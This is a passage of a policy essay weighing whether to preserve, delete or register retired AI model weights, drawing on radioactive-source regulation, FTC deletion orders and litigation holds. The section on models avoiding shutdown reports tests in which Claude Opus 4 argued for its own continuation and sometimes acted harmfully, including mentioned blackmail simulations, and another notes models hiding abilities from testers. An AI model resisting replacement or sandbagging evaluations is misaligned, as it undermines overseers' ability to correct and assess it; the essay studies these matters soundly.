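| Periodic check | Reconciliation every January | Holder confirms that each source is present, at intervals the country may set |
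| When use ends | Nothing to report to the tracking system | Holder must return, transfer, store or dispose of the source at an authorised facility without undue delay, unless the regulator agrees otherwise |
| Money for disposal | Financial assurance above set thresholds | Financial security, or an equivalent, before the regulator authorises any high-activity source |

A European holder keeps a record of each source's identity, location and any transfers. The regulator gets a copy when the holder acquires the source, when the recorded details change, and at intervals the country sets. To close the record, the holder must name the next holder or the disposal or storage facility, so on paper every source can be traced to a holder or facility. The manufacturer engraves or stamps a unique number on the source where practicable, and provides a photograph of the design, which helps people recognise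 a source whose paperwork is missing.

The required financial security is meant to cover the holder's insolvency as well as the ordinary end of use, though the directive lets governments accept an equivalent arrangement. How well such guarantees work when a company fails is a separate question. Governments must also arrange funding to recover orphan sources.

The American system shows more quickly where a strong source has gone. The European rules seem more useful as a model for retired weights, because they require action when use ends and make the owner provide for it in advance. Their weakness is the phrase "without undue delay", which leaves room for a holder to keep postponing the decision.

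### American rule changes up to 2026

For about a decade, GAO has urged the NRC to add Category 3 sources to the tracking system, and the NRC has refused. They disagree partly about the risk that someone could combine smaller quantities into a larger one. In its undercover test, GAO used its licence to get sellers to agree to supply several Category 3 quantities that together made a Category 2 quantity. The NRC says existing controls are adequate, citing a task force of experts from 14 federal agencies and one state organisation that found no significant gaps in the protection of sources beyond those already being addressed.

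GAO also wants sellers of Category 3 material to confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator. Sellers must already check that the licence covers the purchase, but they can rely on the buyer's copy, which may be forged or altered. In December 2022, NRC staff proposed a rule that would have required sellers to confirm licences through the License Verification System or with the issuing authority. The commissioners split two to two, and the project ended on 2 April 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). According to GAO, the NRC had not changed its position on tracking or verification by March 2026. NRC staff have worked on making licences harder to forge, and QR codes are one option.

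Most recent proposals would loosen the rules. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise all its regulations, and in April 2026 the agency proposed to drop the weekly check on Category 2 material. The proposal would also end the requirements to reinvestigate people with unescorted access every ten years and to have a separate programme for maintaining and testing alarms. It would require security refresher training and meetings with local police at least every three years instead of every year, or sooner after certain changes.

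The NRC has some evidence for these cuts. It reports that since 2013 no ten-year reinvestigation has led a licensee to withdraw someone's access. To justify dropping the weekly check, it argues that workers use many Category 2 sources every day and would notice if one disappeared, and that licensees must already monitor for unauthorised removal. The first argument is sound for a radiography camera but not for a disused source in a locked room, which nobody handles. The weekly check may be the only time anyone looks at such a source. Without it, the holder would depend on alarms that it no longer had to test under a set programme.

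A second proposal, from May 2026, deals with smaller sources and with money. Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these changes among others:

- Generally higher thresholds for decommissioning financial assurance, so that fewer licensees would have to set money aside. Isotopes with half-lives of 120 days or less, such as iridium-192, would no longer count towards it.
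- A limit of 36 months instead of two years on holding certain unused devices, with inventories of standby devices every six months instead of every three.
- New general licences for gauges, some medical uses and laboratory equipment. Users would register and pay a fee, without applying for an individual licence.
- No further notice to the NRC, or approval from it, before an oil company follows an already approved procedure for abandoning a source that it cannot retrieve from a borehole.

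The tracking rule looks likely to survive. It is part of the radiation protection standards that the NRC proposed rewriting in July 2026, but the NRC paper on the reporting changes does not list it among the sections to be amended. If the rule survives, the register would continue much as before, with fewer checks on the sources between one January and the next.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final versions of the April and May proposals. In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) told the NRC's chairman that the NRC had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. It also noted that GAO had earlier suggested that Congress consider directing the NRC to update its security measures for Category 3.

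## The case for keeping retired models in custody

International guidance on radioactive sources treats storage as a temporary stage before reuse, return or disposal. People who argue for keeping retired models would instead store the weights indefinitely, because nobody can undo a deletion. Anthropic has promised to keep its released models' weights for as long as the company exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It cites the needs of researchers and users, the risk that models will misbehave to avoid replacement, and the possible welfare of the models. Courts and accident investigators may also need an old model as evidence. These arguments vary widely in strength, and most of them require a model that still runs, which takes more than storing a file.

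### Research on past models

A good deal of published research depends on models that outsiders can no longer run. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018 and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6 per cent of those papers relied on at least one deprecated model, and 34.3 per cent on at least one that had been shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these companies was no longer available. The shutdown figures are almost certainly higher now, because 6,513 of the papers used GPT-4, which OpenAI shut down in October.

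Biomedical research has the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models, of which 41.6 per cent concerned a model whose retirement date fell within two years of the citing paper's publication. A third of the papers that cited Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it.

Few people dispute that research is a good reason to preserve old models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, opposes Anthropic's preservation commitment overall but accepts that researchers need old models, for instance to measure how fast AI is improving. *AI Model History is Being Lost* adds that future historians will be unable to revisit models that existed only as hosted services.

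Storing the weights doesn't by itself help researchers. Anthropic keeps its weights, yet its deprecation page lists lost research access as a downside of retirement. Outside scientists benefit only if the company also runs the model for them, as Anthropic does on request for Claude Opus 3. They also need to know which model to ask for. Only 14 per cent of the closed-model mentions that Dong and colleagues collected gave an exact version, so even with a complete archive, researchers couldn't tell which version of "GPT-4" many papers had used.

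Demand for any one model would probably be modest. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) estimates that a frontier model stays relevant to researchers for one to two years. A slow service that runs old models on request therefore seems more realistic than keeping them all permanently online.

### Restoring a service

Companies sometimes withdraw a model and then want it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025 after users protested. Häggström considers those users' attachment misguided but finds the commercial argument for keeping old models understandable.

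*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how providers change their models, describes a more recent case. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and Fable 5 then returned with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. If Anthropic had deleted the weights in June, it would have had to train the model again. But the gap lasted less than three weeks, so the case is much stronger evidence for a waiting period before deletion than for keeping weights for decades.

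The weights also account for little of the cost of restoring a service. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, describes two larger costs. Engineers have to keep an old model compatible with changing systems. The company must also either keep expensive processors ready for occasional requests or start the model up each time, which is slow. Mowshowitz says he doesn't know these costs to the nearest order of magnitude. He still thinks companies should keep their major models available, at a higher price and lower speed if necessary.

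### Evidence for courts and investigators

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention evidence. The argument has developed mostly in 2026, as organisations began to rely on rented models for decisions about people.

Facchini tested how long an audit of an AI model remains valid. The study gave models the same start-up pitch, changing only the founder's name and university, and asked them whether to invest and how much. Facchini repeated the audit over 13 months, making 248,400 requests in all. A year after the first round, two of the four original models had been retired, and the host had withdrawn a third, DeepSeek V3.1, from the service Facchini used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, still responded under the same name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The replacement models also favoured these graduates, to differing degrees.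 Anyone wanting to check the 2025 figures could now repeat the test only on DeepSeek V3.1, because its weights are public.

For a regulator, this isn't a strong reason to keep the old models. A retired model makes no more decisions, and the regulator needs a new audit of its replacement. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a model changes and a version label on every response.

*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) separates the record of a decision from the model that produced it. When a court reviews a past decision, the record can show that the model turned down an application and on what information, but not whether the model would have approved the same application under another name. To find out, someone must run the model again, unless that exact change was tested before the model was retired.

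The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents for ten years and the logs they control for at least six months, but it doesn't require them to keep the model available. In a sample of 22 retirements at three companies, Ku and Siddiqui found a median time from release to retirement of 16.45 months. The documents could therefore outlast the service by more than eight years.

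Asking a replacement model what a retired model would have decided is risky. Ku and Siddiqui compared decisions by Llama 3.3 70B with those of GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommended as a replacement. The models disagreed on 19 of 50 test cases (38 per cent). Llama approved 23 of the cases and GPT-OSS approved 6. The comparison reanalysed existing data, and the models had run with different settings, including a much higher limit on the length of GPT-OSS's answers. The settings may explain some of the gap, but it is still far too wide for a court to treat one model as a substitute for the other.

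In an earlier paper, *The Retiring Witness*, Siddiqui proposes "evidentiary model escrow" as a remedy. A developer would deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it only on conditions agreed beforehand. A court could later have the model run without relying on the developer, which may well be the defendant. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* adds a way to identify the right copy. The developer would publish a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) for every version it deploys, and the copy in escrow would have to match it.

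Escrow has at least three weaknesses:

- It creates another copy of the weights outside the developer's control, and the escrow agent has to guard that copy as well as the developer guards its own.
- A rerun may not settle the matter. Ku and Siddiqui report that even on settings meant to make answers repeatable, 2 in 100 combinations of model and case produced different decisions over three runs. The explanations varied much more, changing in 40 of 100 combinations for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for the GPT-OSS models. A restored model is better evidence of what it would have decided than of why.
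- A claimant may never get to use it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) warn that AI decisions may become impossible to contest in practice without special access, knowledge or support.

Keeping every retired model in escrow would be hard to justify, since most will never be involved in a lawsuit. The case is stronger for models that made consequential decisions about people or were involved in serious incidents. For example, if the weights of the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in still exist, investigators could rerun the model under controlled conditions and change one thing at a time.

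### Models that act to avoid shutdown

Anthropic's safety argument starts from tests of Claude Opus 4. In fictional scenarios where the model was about to be taken offline and replaced, it argued for its own continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic says the response should include both training models to react better and making real retirements less threatening to them. Keeping the weights is meant to help make retirement less threatening.

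Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could have qualified its account of how readily the model misbehaved, but he argues more broadly that future models will learn from their training data how companies treated earlier ones, and will form expectations from it. A company that wants later models to cooperate should therefore build a record of cooperation now, even if it doubts that today's models matter morally.

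Häggström rejects this line of reasoning, although he knows of the evidence, including simulations in which models facing shutdown attempted blackmail and even murder. He argues that a society has already conceded too much if it arranges its affairs to avoid angering an AI. If a company has to adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke its own AI into dangerous behaviour, he says, it should never have built and deployed that AI.

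This is a strong objection to counting preservation as a safety measure, but a weaker one to preservation itself, since a company that stores weights for researchers isn't giving in to a threat. Häggström's advice also comes late for companies that have already deployed such models.

A more practical doubt is whether the promise works. The essay *Model weight preservation* argues that a capable model might not regard a stored file as its own survival, and so might take no comfort from it. Training it to believe otherwise would be fragile, and a model that saw through the attempt might consider it hostile. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 objected most to a successor with different values, and archiving the old model does not change its successor. The tests Anthropic cites show how a model behaves when it faces replacement, but not whether a promise to keep its weights changes that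 behaviour.

### The welfare of the models

Anthropic calls welfare its most speculative reason for keeping retired models. The idea is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and that retirement might harm them. Häggström thinks this possibility deserves some precaution. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses the idea as "bizarre science fiction", although he fully supports archiving weights for other reasons.

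*Model weight preservation* takes the possibility seriously and still doubts that storage would help. It approves of the commitment as a precedent, because AI companies rarely do anything out of concern for digital minds, and because avoiding irreversible actions is a good habit. Its doubts are about what exactly would survive. If there is a being that matters morally, it might be one of these:

- The model in the abstract, which exists as long as at least one copy of it does. Storing the weights preserves this, but perhaps in the way that storing your DNA preserves something of you. If scientists later grew people from your DNA and gave them happy lives, you would not have survived, and their happiness would not make up for your suffering.
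- A particular piece of hardware running the model. One archived file elsewhere would not save it, and keeping all the hardware would be ruinously expensive.
- A single conversation, which may pass through many machines. Keeping one of those machines, or a copy of the weights, would probably not keep the conversation going.

The essay acknowledges a weakness in the DNA comparison. Weights contain most of what shapes a model's thinking, whereas DNA doesn't contain a person's memories or character. The essay argues in reply that even an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not keep you alive. Readers who think survival consists entirely in psychological similarity won't accept that argument, and on their view storage may do more good than the essay allows.

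The essay suggests some cheap improvements, such as keeping the first hardware copy of a model and asking models about preservation in their retirement interviews. In the author's conversations with them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly. Such answers are weak evidence. Anthropic warns that context and a model's trust in the company can bias its answers in a retirement interview.

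The best version of the welfare argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is right, and keeping the weights lets a company act on a better answer later. That justifies a small expense, but not a large one or a serious risk to people.

### What a runnable archive needs

*Model weight preservation* assumes that a promise to keep "weights" also covers the architecture and the code that runs the model. A custodian should put that in writing, and should keep other things besides these three.

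| What to keep | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer, architecture and running code | The model doesn't run |
| Settings, such as randomness, answer length and reasoning effort | The model runs but may give different answers |
| Dated system prompts, safety filters and connected tools | The restored model differs from the product people used |
| Compatible software libraries and processors | The code fails, or needs rewriting for new machines |
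| Test questions with the original answers | Nobody can tell whether the restored model behaves as it used to |

The middle rows are easy to neglect. According to Facchini, OpenAI warns customers that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, and that these changes can alter the output of an unchanged model. Anthropic promises to keep named versions fixed, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later* (2026) points out that prompts change even faster. An archive therefore needs a dated series of prompts, not just the last one.

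Some of the material needed to repeat a retired model's decision belongs to other companies. If a bank used a rented model to assess loans, the bank wrote the instructions and supplied the applicant's data, so the developer could restore the model perfectly and still be unable to repeat the decision. To preserve the evidence, the bank would have to keep those instructions and data, and its records and the developer's would need to identify the same version of the model.

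Hardware is the part most likely to fail over thirty years. A custodian could keep some old processors, or adapt the code as machines change and check the results against the model's original outputs. Either way, someone has to run the model from time to time. Otherwise, the custodian may not discover that a library or key is missing until after the engineers who knew the system have left.

### What storage costs

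Storing a retired model is cheap. A large model and the software to run it take up several terabytes, which cost a few hundred dollars a year to keep on ordinary cloud storage, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundant copies. For any model that cost more than $10 million to train, that is less than 0.1 per cent of the training cost. *Model weight preservation* gives a lower figure of under $100 a year for one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that figure came from three chatbots.

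The $10,000 covers one finished model. A hundred full training states of the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost perhaps a hundred times as much, which is still small compared with the cost of training. The estimate also leaves out the engineers who keep the model runnable and the processors for any rerun.

Its main omission is high-grade security. Ordinary cloud storage protects well against disk failure but may not stop theft by a state's intelligence service. Spare copies protect against loss, but they conflict with RAND's advice to keep weights on few systems, because each one gives a thief another target. Two or three copies in separate, well-guarded places may be a sensible compromise.

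A company that already guards its current models can add old ones to the same vault for very little. A custodian that held only retired models, such as an escrow agent or whoever took over a bankrupt laboratory's archive, would have to pay for the whole vault, and thirty years of guards, monitoring and staff vetting would cost far more than $10,000.

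## The case for destroying weights

A custodian has to guard a stored model for as long as the file exists, and one failure can be enough to lose control of it. Deleting the file ends both that risk and the cost of guarding it. Nobody can steal, leak or misuse a deleted file, or inherit it from a bankrupt company.

Even a small yearly risk of theft becomes large over decades. If thieves have a probability *p* of stealing any one copy in a year, and the risks are independent, the chance that they get at least one of *n* copies within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). At 1 per cent a year, that is about 2 per cent for one copy kept for two years, 26 per cent for one copy kept for thirty years, and 60 per cent for three copies kept for thirty years. The 1 per cent rate is only an illustration, and the figure for three copies is probably too high because copies at one company would share some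 weaknesses.

Deletion does not affect copies already outside the developer's control, and outsiders may have to take the developer's word that it happened. People will also still know how to train such a model. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a training run that needs 27,000 processors today would need 1,000 in three years. Destroying a dangerous model may therefore only delay the development of a similar one.

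### A model found to be dangerous after release

Häggström argues against Anthropic's preservation promise by imagining that customers are already using a new Claude model when the company discovers that it has extreme abilities in making biological weapons, in cybersecurity or in improving itself. He thinks this is plausible because tests before release are unreliable. A capable model may hide its abilities from testers, and since GPT-4's release in 2023 people have kept finding new abilities in models for months after launch.

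Anthropic would have to shut such a model down quickly. If it then kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the model or a related one might copy them elsewhere. Häggström concludes that if the danger were severe enough, Anthropic should break its promise. He adds that if such a situation is plausible, the company shouldn't have made the promise at all.

A past promise would be a weak reason for Anthropic to keep weights that could help kill large numbers of people. That doesn't clearly make the promise a mistake, since Anthropic could add an exception for severe danger. Researchers and users could rely less on the promise if the company could drop it by declaring an emergency, but a narrow exception that required someone outside the company to confirm the danger would probably preserve most of the promise's value. Without an exception, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping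 its word and protecting the public during a crisis.

### Offline storage with a deletion date

A reader commenting on Häggström's essay proposes, as a compromise, that the company move the weights to an offline, maximum-security facility, where safety researchers could study why the model behaved dangerously. Under this proposal, the company might also set a date for permanently deleting the weights.

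Keeping a retired model only in an offline research facility would block theft over a network and make it much harder for the model to copy itself out. It would also leave far fewer copies, since a model in service runs on many machines. Research on the model could be valuable because the same training methods may have produced the same abilities in the company's newer models. But researchers can't learn much from a model without running it, so the facility needs processors, staff and some way to bring tools in and take results out. The remaining risk comes mainly from people, since a member of staff could smuggle out a drive.

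The deletion date may be difficult to keep, because the researchers will probably have unfinished work and a good reason to ask for another year. The date is more likely to hold if the company sets it before the study begins and deletion goes ahead unless someone outside the study approves an extension in writing. With those conditions, the proposal seems better than immediate deletion in most cases. The exceptions are when the model is so dangerous that even a small chance of theft over a few months is too much, or when the company has no facility it can trust.

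### Deletion ordered by law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies destroy models because of how they had obtained the training data, not because of what the models could do. Everalbum, for example, had built face recognition models with photos from users of its photo app, Ever. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* quotes a statement by Commissioner Rohit Chopra that the company must "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Chopra called this a change of course, since commissioners had previously let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

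The table gives the main terms of three orders. The terms for Everalbum come from the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* reports that the agreement became final after a consultation that drew only three public comments. The terms for Kurbo, WW International's weight-management app for children, come from an FTC (2022) announcement and a law firm's summary, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The terms for the pharmacy chain Rite Aid come from the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

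| Company | Models to destroy | Deadline | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Any developed wholly or partly with biometric information from Ever's users | 90 days | Delete the photos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts within 30 days |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Any developed wholly or partly with children's personal information from the app | 90 days | Publish a retention schedule; keep children's data for no more than a year after last use |
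| Rite Aid (2024) | Any derived wholly or partly from customers' images used for face recognition | 45 days | Within 60 days, tell outside recipients to delete their copies; no face recognition in stores for five years |

All three companies had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or the models, demand written confirmation of deletion from them, and forward the replies to the FTC. A company can comply with such an order only if it has an inventory that shows who has its models.

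Read literally, the words "in whole or in part" could require the destruction of an entire large language model, and everything built from it, over a few thousand improperly obtained records among trillions of words of training text. Retraining without those records could cost many millions of dollars.

The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over sharing users' data. The order bars them from misrepresenting how they collect and disclose personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). Commissioner Mark Meador said that day that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures", but he did not rule out any option, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data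 deletion remedies*. In June, an FTC order against an education technology company dealt with excess data, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026).

The OkCupid case still led Clarifai, a face recognition company that the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, to delete models. Clarifai had received about three million OkCupid photos in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified their deletion to the FTC on 7 April and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The certification came twelve years after the transfer, long enough for a model to be copied or built into other products.

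Copyright law also lets American courts order the destruction of infringing copies and of the "masters" or other articles used to reproduce them (statute quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Deletion is not infringement*, 2025). The settlement with authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* requires Anthropic to destroy its original files of pirated books, but these are training data, not weights.

Courts disagree about whether model weights can be an infringing copy. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled that versions 3.5 and 4 of the music generator Suno contained memorised songs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that Suno must stop storing six works in the model's parameters and stop offering that model in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales had found that the image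 generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images in its weights. Suno can appeal the Munich injunction, which does not order it to destroy the model. But the court relied on copies stored on servers in Germany, so an archived copy there might breach the injunction even if nobody ran it.

### Duties to preserve

In the United States, a company must also preserve relevant evidence once it knows, or reasonably should know, that a lawsuit is coming. The instruction to staff to stop deleting is called a litigation hold. If data is lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it can't be restored or replaced, a court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the court can tell the jury to assume the lost data was unfavorable to the company, or decide the case against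 it. Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), an article by lawyers at McGuireWoods, notes that the federal rules make no exception for AI data. The rules cover data stored in any medium, which would almost certainly include weights.

Such a duty can be broad. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might require it to delete. Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The general duty had ended by late October, but Willison (2025) notes that the logs already saved remained accessible and that OpenAI still had to keep data from accounts flagged by the *New York Times*. A court could make a similar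 order for weights if a case depended on what a model had memorised or how it made decisions.

A general appeal to privacy won't excuse deletion. The law firm Troutman describes a trademark case, *Drips v. Teledrip*, in which a company had notice of a lawsuit and then began deleting its internal messages after seven days instead of keeping them indefinitely. The company cited California's privacy law and an international standard. The court found that neither required the deletion, and ordered the jury to presume that the lost messages were unfavourable to the company. Troutman also warns against keeping too much, because many privacy laws limit the retention of personal data, and advises companies to lift a hold on deletion when the case ends.

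Record-keeping rules conflict with deletion less often, because a company can usually keep the records and destroy the model. The European Union's rule on technical documents allows this, and the Everalbum order itself required the company to keep proof of its compliance.

### When the duties collide

The FTC anticipated this problem in the Everalbum order. The company could keep a model if another legal obligation required it, including the rules on evidence in pending litigation. It had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and which obligation prevented deletion. Once that obligation ended, it had 30 days to confirm under oath that it had destroyed the material.

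Suppose a regulator orders a developer on 1 March 2027 to destroy a model within 90 days, on the same terms. On 1 April a rejected loan applicant sues over a decision in which a bank used the model. The developer should then take these steps:

1. Stop all automatic deletion of the weights and the software needed to run them. If it could see the lawsuit coming, it should have done this before 1 April.
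2. Take the model out of service. The exception lets the developer hold evidence but not go on selling the product.
3. Put one complete copy in secure storage, check that it runs, and ask the court to confirm that this copy is enough. The developer can then delete the duplicates, since it can replace anything lost with them.
4. By 30 May, swear to the regulator that it has destroyed the rest, and identify the remaining copy and the lawsuit.
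5. Delete that copy when the duty to preserve it ends. If that happens on 10 September 2028, the sworn confirmation is due by 10 October.

The Rite Aid order has a shorter exception, "unless prohibited by law". Under wording like that, a developer would be wise to ask both the regulator and the court in writing before deleting anything. A public promise to preserve weights, like Anthropic's, would probably not count as a legal obligation under either order.

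Häggström's emergency is harder because the company is under no order to delete the weights. If a deployed model has just helped someone do serious harm, lawsuits are already foreseeable, and the weights may be the main evidence. Deleting them that night could look like a cover-up even if the motive was safety. The company should shut the model down, move one copy offline and ask a court for permission to destroy it. If it can't wait, it should record why and tell the likely parties to a lawsuit, which would help show that it didn't mean to hide evidence. It might still face lesser sanctions.

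The reason for a deletion matters even when the deletion is routine. OpenAI deleted two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, that contained books from the pirate library LibGen, and gave "non-use" as the reason. ArcaMax quotes the judge as saying that these were the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 she ordered the company to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion, because they could show that any infringement was wilful. OpenAI's explanation would have been easier to believe if the company had regularly deleted unused datasets under a written schedule.

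### Surplus checkpoints and versions without refusals

The case for deletion is strongest for files that nobody needs. Guidance on radioactive sources treats storage as temporary. A time limit makes sense because staff leave and owners lose interest while the source is still dangerous, as happened at Delhi University.

The same reasoning applies to surplus weights, and a developer has less excuse for delay because it can delete them without waiting for a disposal site. But a developer may be unable to recreate a particular model exactly, whereas a laboratory can buy another cobalt source. A fixed time limit therefore suits surplus files better than a company's major released models.

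Anthropic's promise and OpenAI's governance framework set no time limits for surplus files. The purpose of each file suggests one:

| File | Reason to keep it | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Full training state | Restarting an interrupted run | A later state loads correctly, or training ends |
| Series of checkpoints | Research on how the model learned | The planned studies are complete |
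| Checkpoints from around the time a fault appeared | Finding the cause | The investigation closes |
| Version without refusals | Testing the worst that misuse could do | The tests are complete and no retest is due |
| Unreleased base model | Starting point for other models | No model in development depends on it |

The developer can keep just the 16-bit weights for researchers who only want to run old checkpoints, which takes up a sixth of the space. A stolen file without the optimiser state is also less useful for resuming the original training.

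A version that doesn't refuse harmful requests should have the shortest storage limit, because a thief could misuse it immediately. The developer loses little by deleting it, since it can usually make another from the released model if it needs to repeat a test. But while the released model remains in storage, deletion mainly protects against thieves who lack the skill or equipment to remove that model's refusals themselves.

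Neither the team that made a file nor the company's lawyers should decide alone how long to keep it. The team can nearly always imagine a future use, and the lawyers may prefer to lose evidence that could hurt the company. When someone saves a file for more than a few weeks, a named custodian could require a written purpose and an expiry date, and delete the file on that date by default. The legal team could stop a deletion only by identifying an actual or expected legal case, and the safety team could demand that a file be deleted sooner. Keeping a model version without refusals past its expiry date should need approval from someone outside the team that uses it.

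## The case for a register overseen by a regulator

Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word that it has kept or deleted its old models. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights includes no outside check, and the FTC demands sworn proof of deletion only from companies it has already taken action against. A register would give an outside body a standing record of which powerful models exist, who holds them and when they change hands. That body could then check whether a company had kept or deleted a model as announced, though the register wouldn't settle which the company should do.

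### Why a company's word may not be enough

Most people who argue for outside oversight have new models in mind. In a bill on frontier AI, the Illinois General Assembly found that not all developers had reported consistently enough to protect the public, and concluded that reporting should be mandatory and standardised. Senator Adam Schiff of California (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress let technology companies regulate themselves over social media and foreign interference online, and failed both times. Representative Sara Jacobs wants rules under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

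These arguments are stronger for stored models in one respect. Customers notice when a company withdraws a product, but they cannot tell when someone has copied an archived model onto a spare drive, or when the last engineer who knew where it was has resigned. But a stored model does no harm while nobody is running it, so the case for registering it depends on what a thief or a careless new owner could do with it.

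A record made in advance would also save time in an emergency. Suppose researchers discover that a model retired two years ago is much better at cyberattacks than anyone had realised. The regulator needs to know who received copies to have them all locked down, and the company may no longer remember. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes a similar point about serious incidents. By the time a company learns of one, the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost, so the company has to start keeping track before anything goes wrong.

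### The European Code's internal registry

Developers who sign the Code commit to protecting a model's weights until the weights are publicly available for download or "securely deleted". A company can stop monitoring a model's effects once it withdraws the model from the market, but it must keep protecting the weights. The Code's glossary doesn't define secure deletion. Closed models are exempt from this commitment if they are less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

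Appendix 4.2 of the Code deals with unreleased weights. One of its aims is accountability for all stored copies, and the method it gives is a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds them. The appendix also calls for these protections:

- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- regular inspections of data centres for unauthorised people and devices

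Signatories can replace any of these measures, including the registry, with another that achieves the same aim, but they have to justify the change to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, so they have committed to a registry or an equivalent. OpenAI's own governance framework contains no inventory, so this commitment goes further.

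The company keeps the registry internally. Before launching a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model's versions, risks and security measures, but doesn't have to include the list of copies. If it shelves the model before launch, it doesn't have to send the report. A signatory should tell the AI Office about a theft of weights within five days of becoming aware of it, so this rule helps only if the company notices the theft.

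The EU's AI Act itself comes a little closer to an outside register. Providers must notify the European Commission of models that pose systemic risk, and the Commission must publish a list of them. The public would learn from the list that a model exists, but not how many copies there are or who has them.

The Code is also voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. They must still meet the AI Act's security requirements for any models those requirements cover, but they can do so without a registry. Since both companies publish many of their weights, this gap matters most for the models whose weights they have not published.

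### California's law on frontier models

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's SB 53 as the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 to make developers more transparent (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have set up a state agency called the Board of Frontier Models, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 created no such board.

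SB 53 covers stored models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework for managing such risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. The framework should therefore take into account any dangerous model in a developer's archive, but the developer doesn't have to tell the state what the archive contains.

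California and New York have weaker rules on reporting theft than Europe does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that both states count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm. If someone steals a retired model and hasn't yet hurt anyone with it, the developer may not have to report the theft. By the time harm occurs, the thief could have made any number of copies. A register would need to make the loss itself reportable.

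Illinois has since passed its own law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Standards for decommissioning

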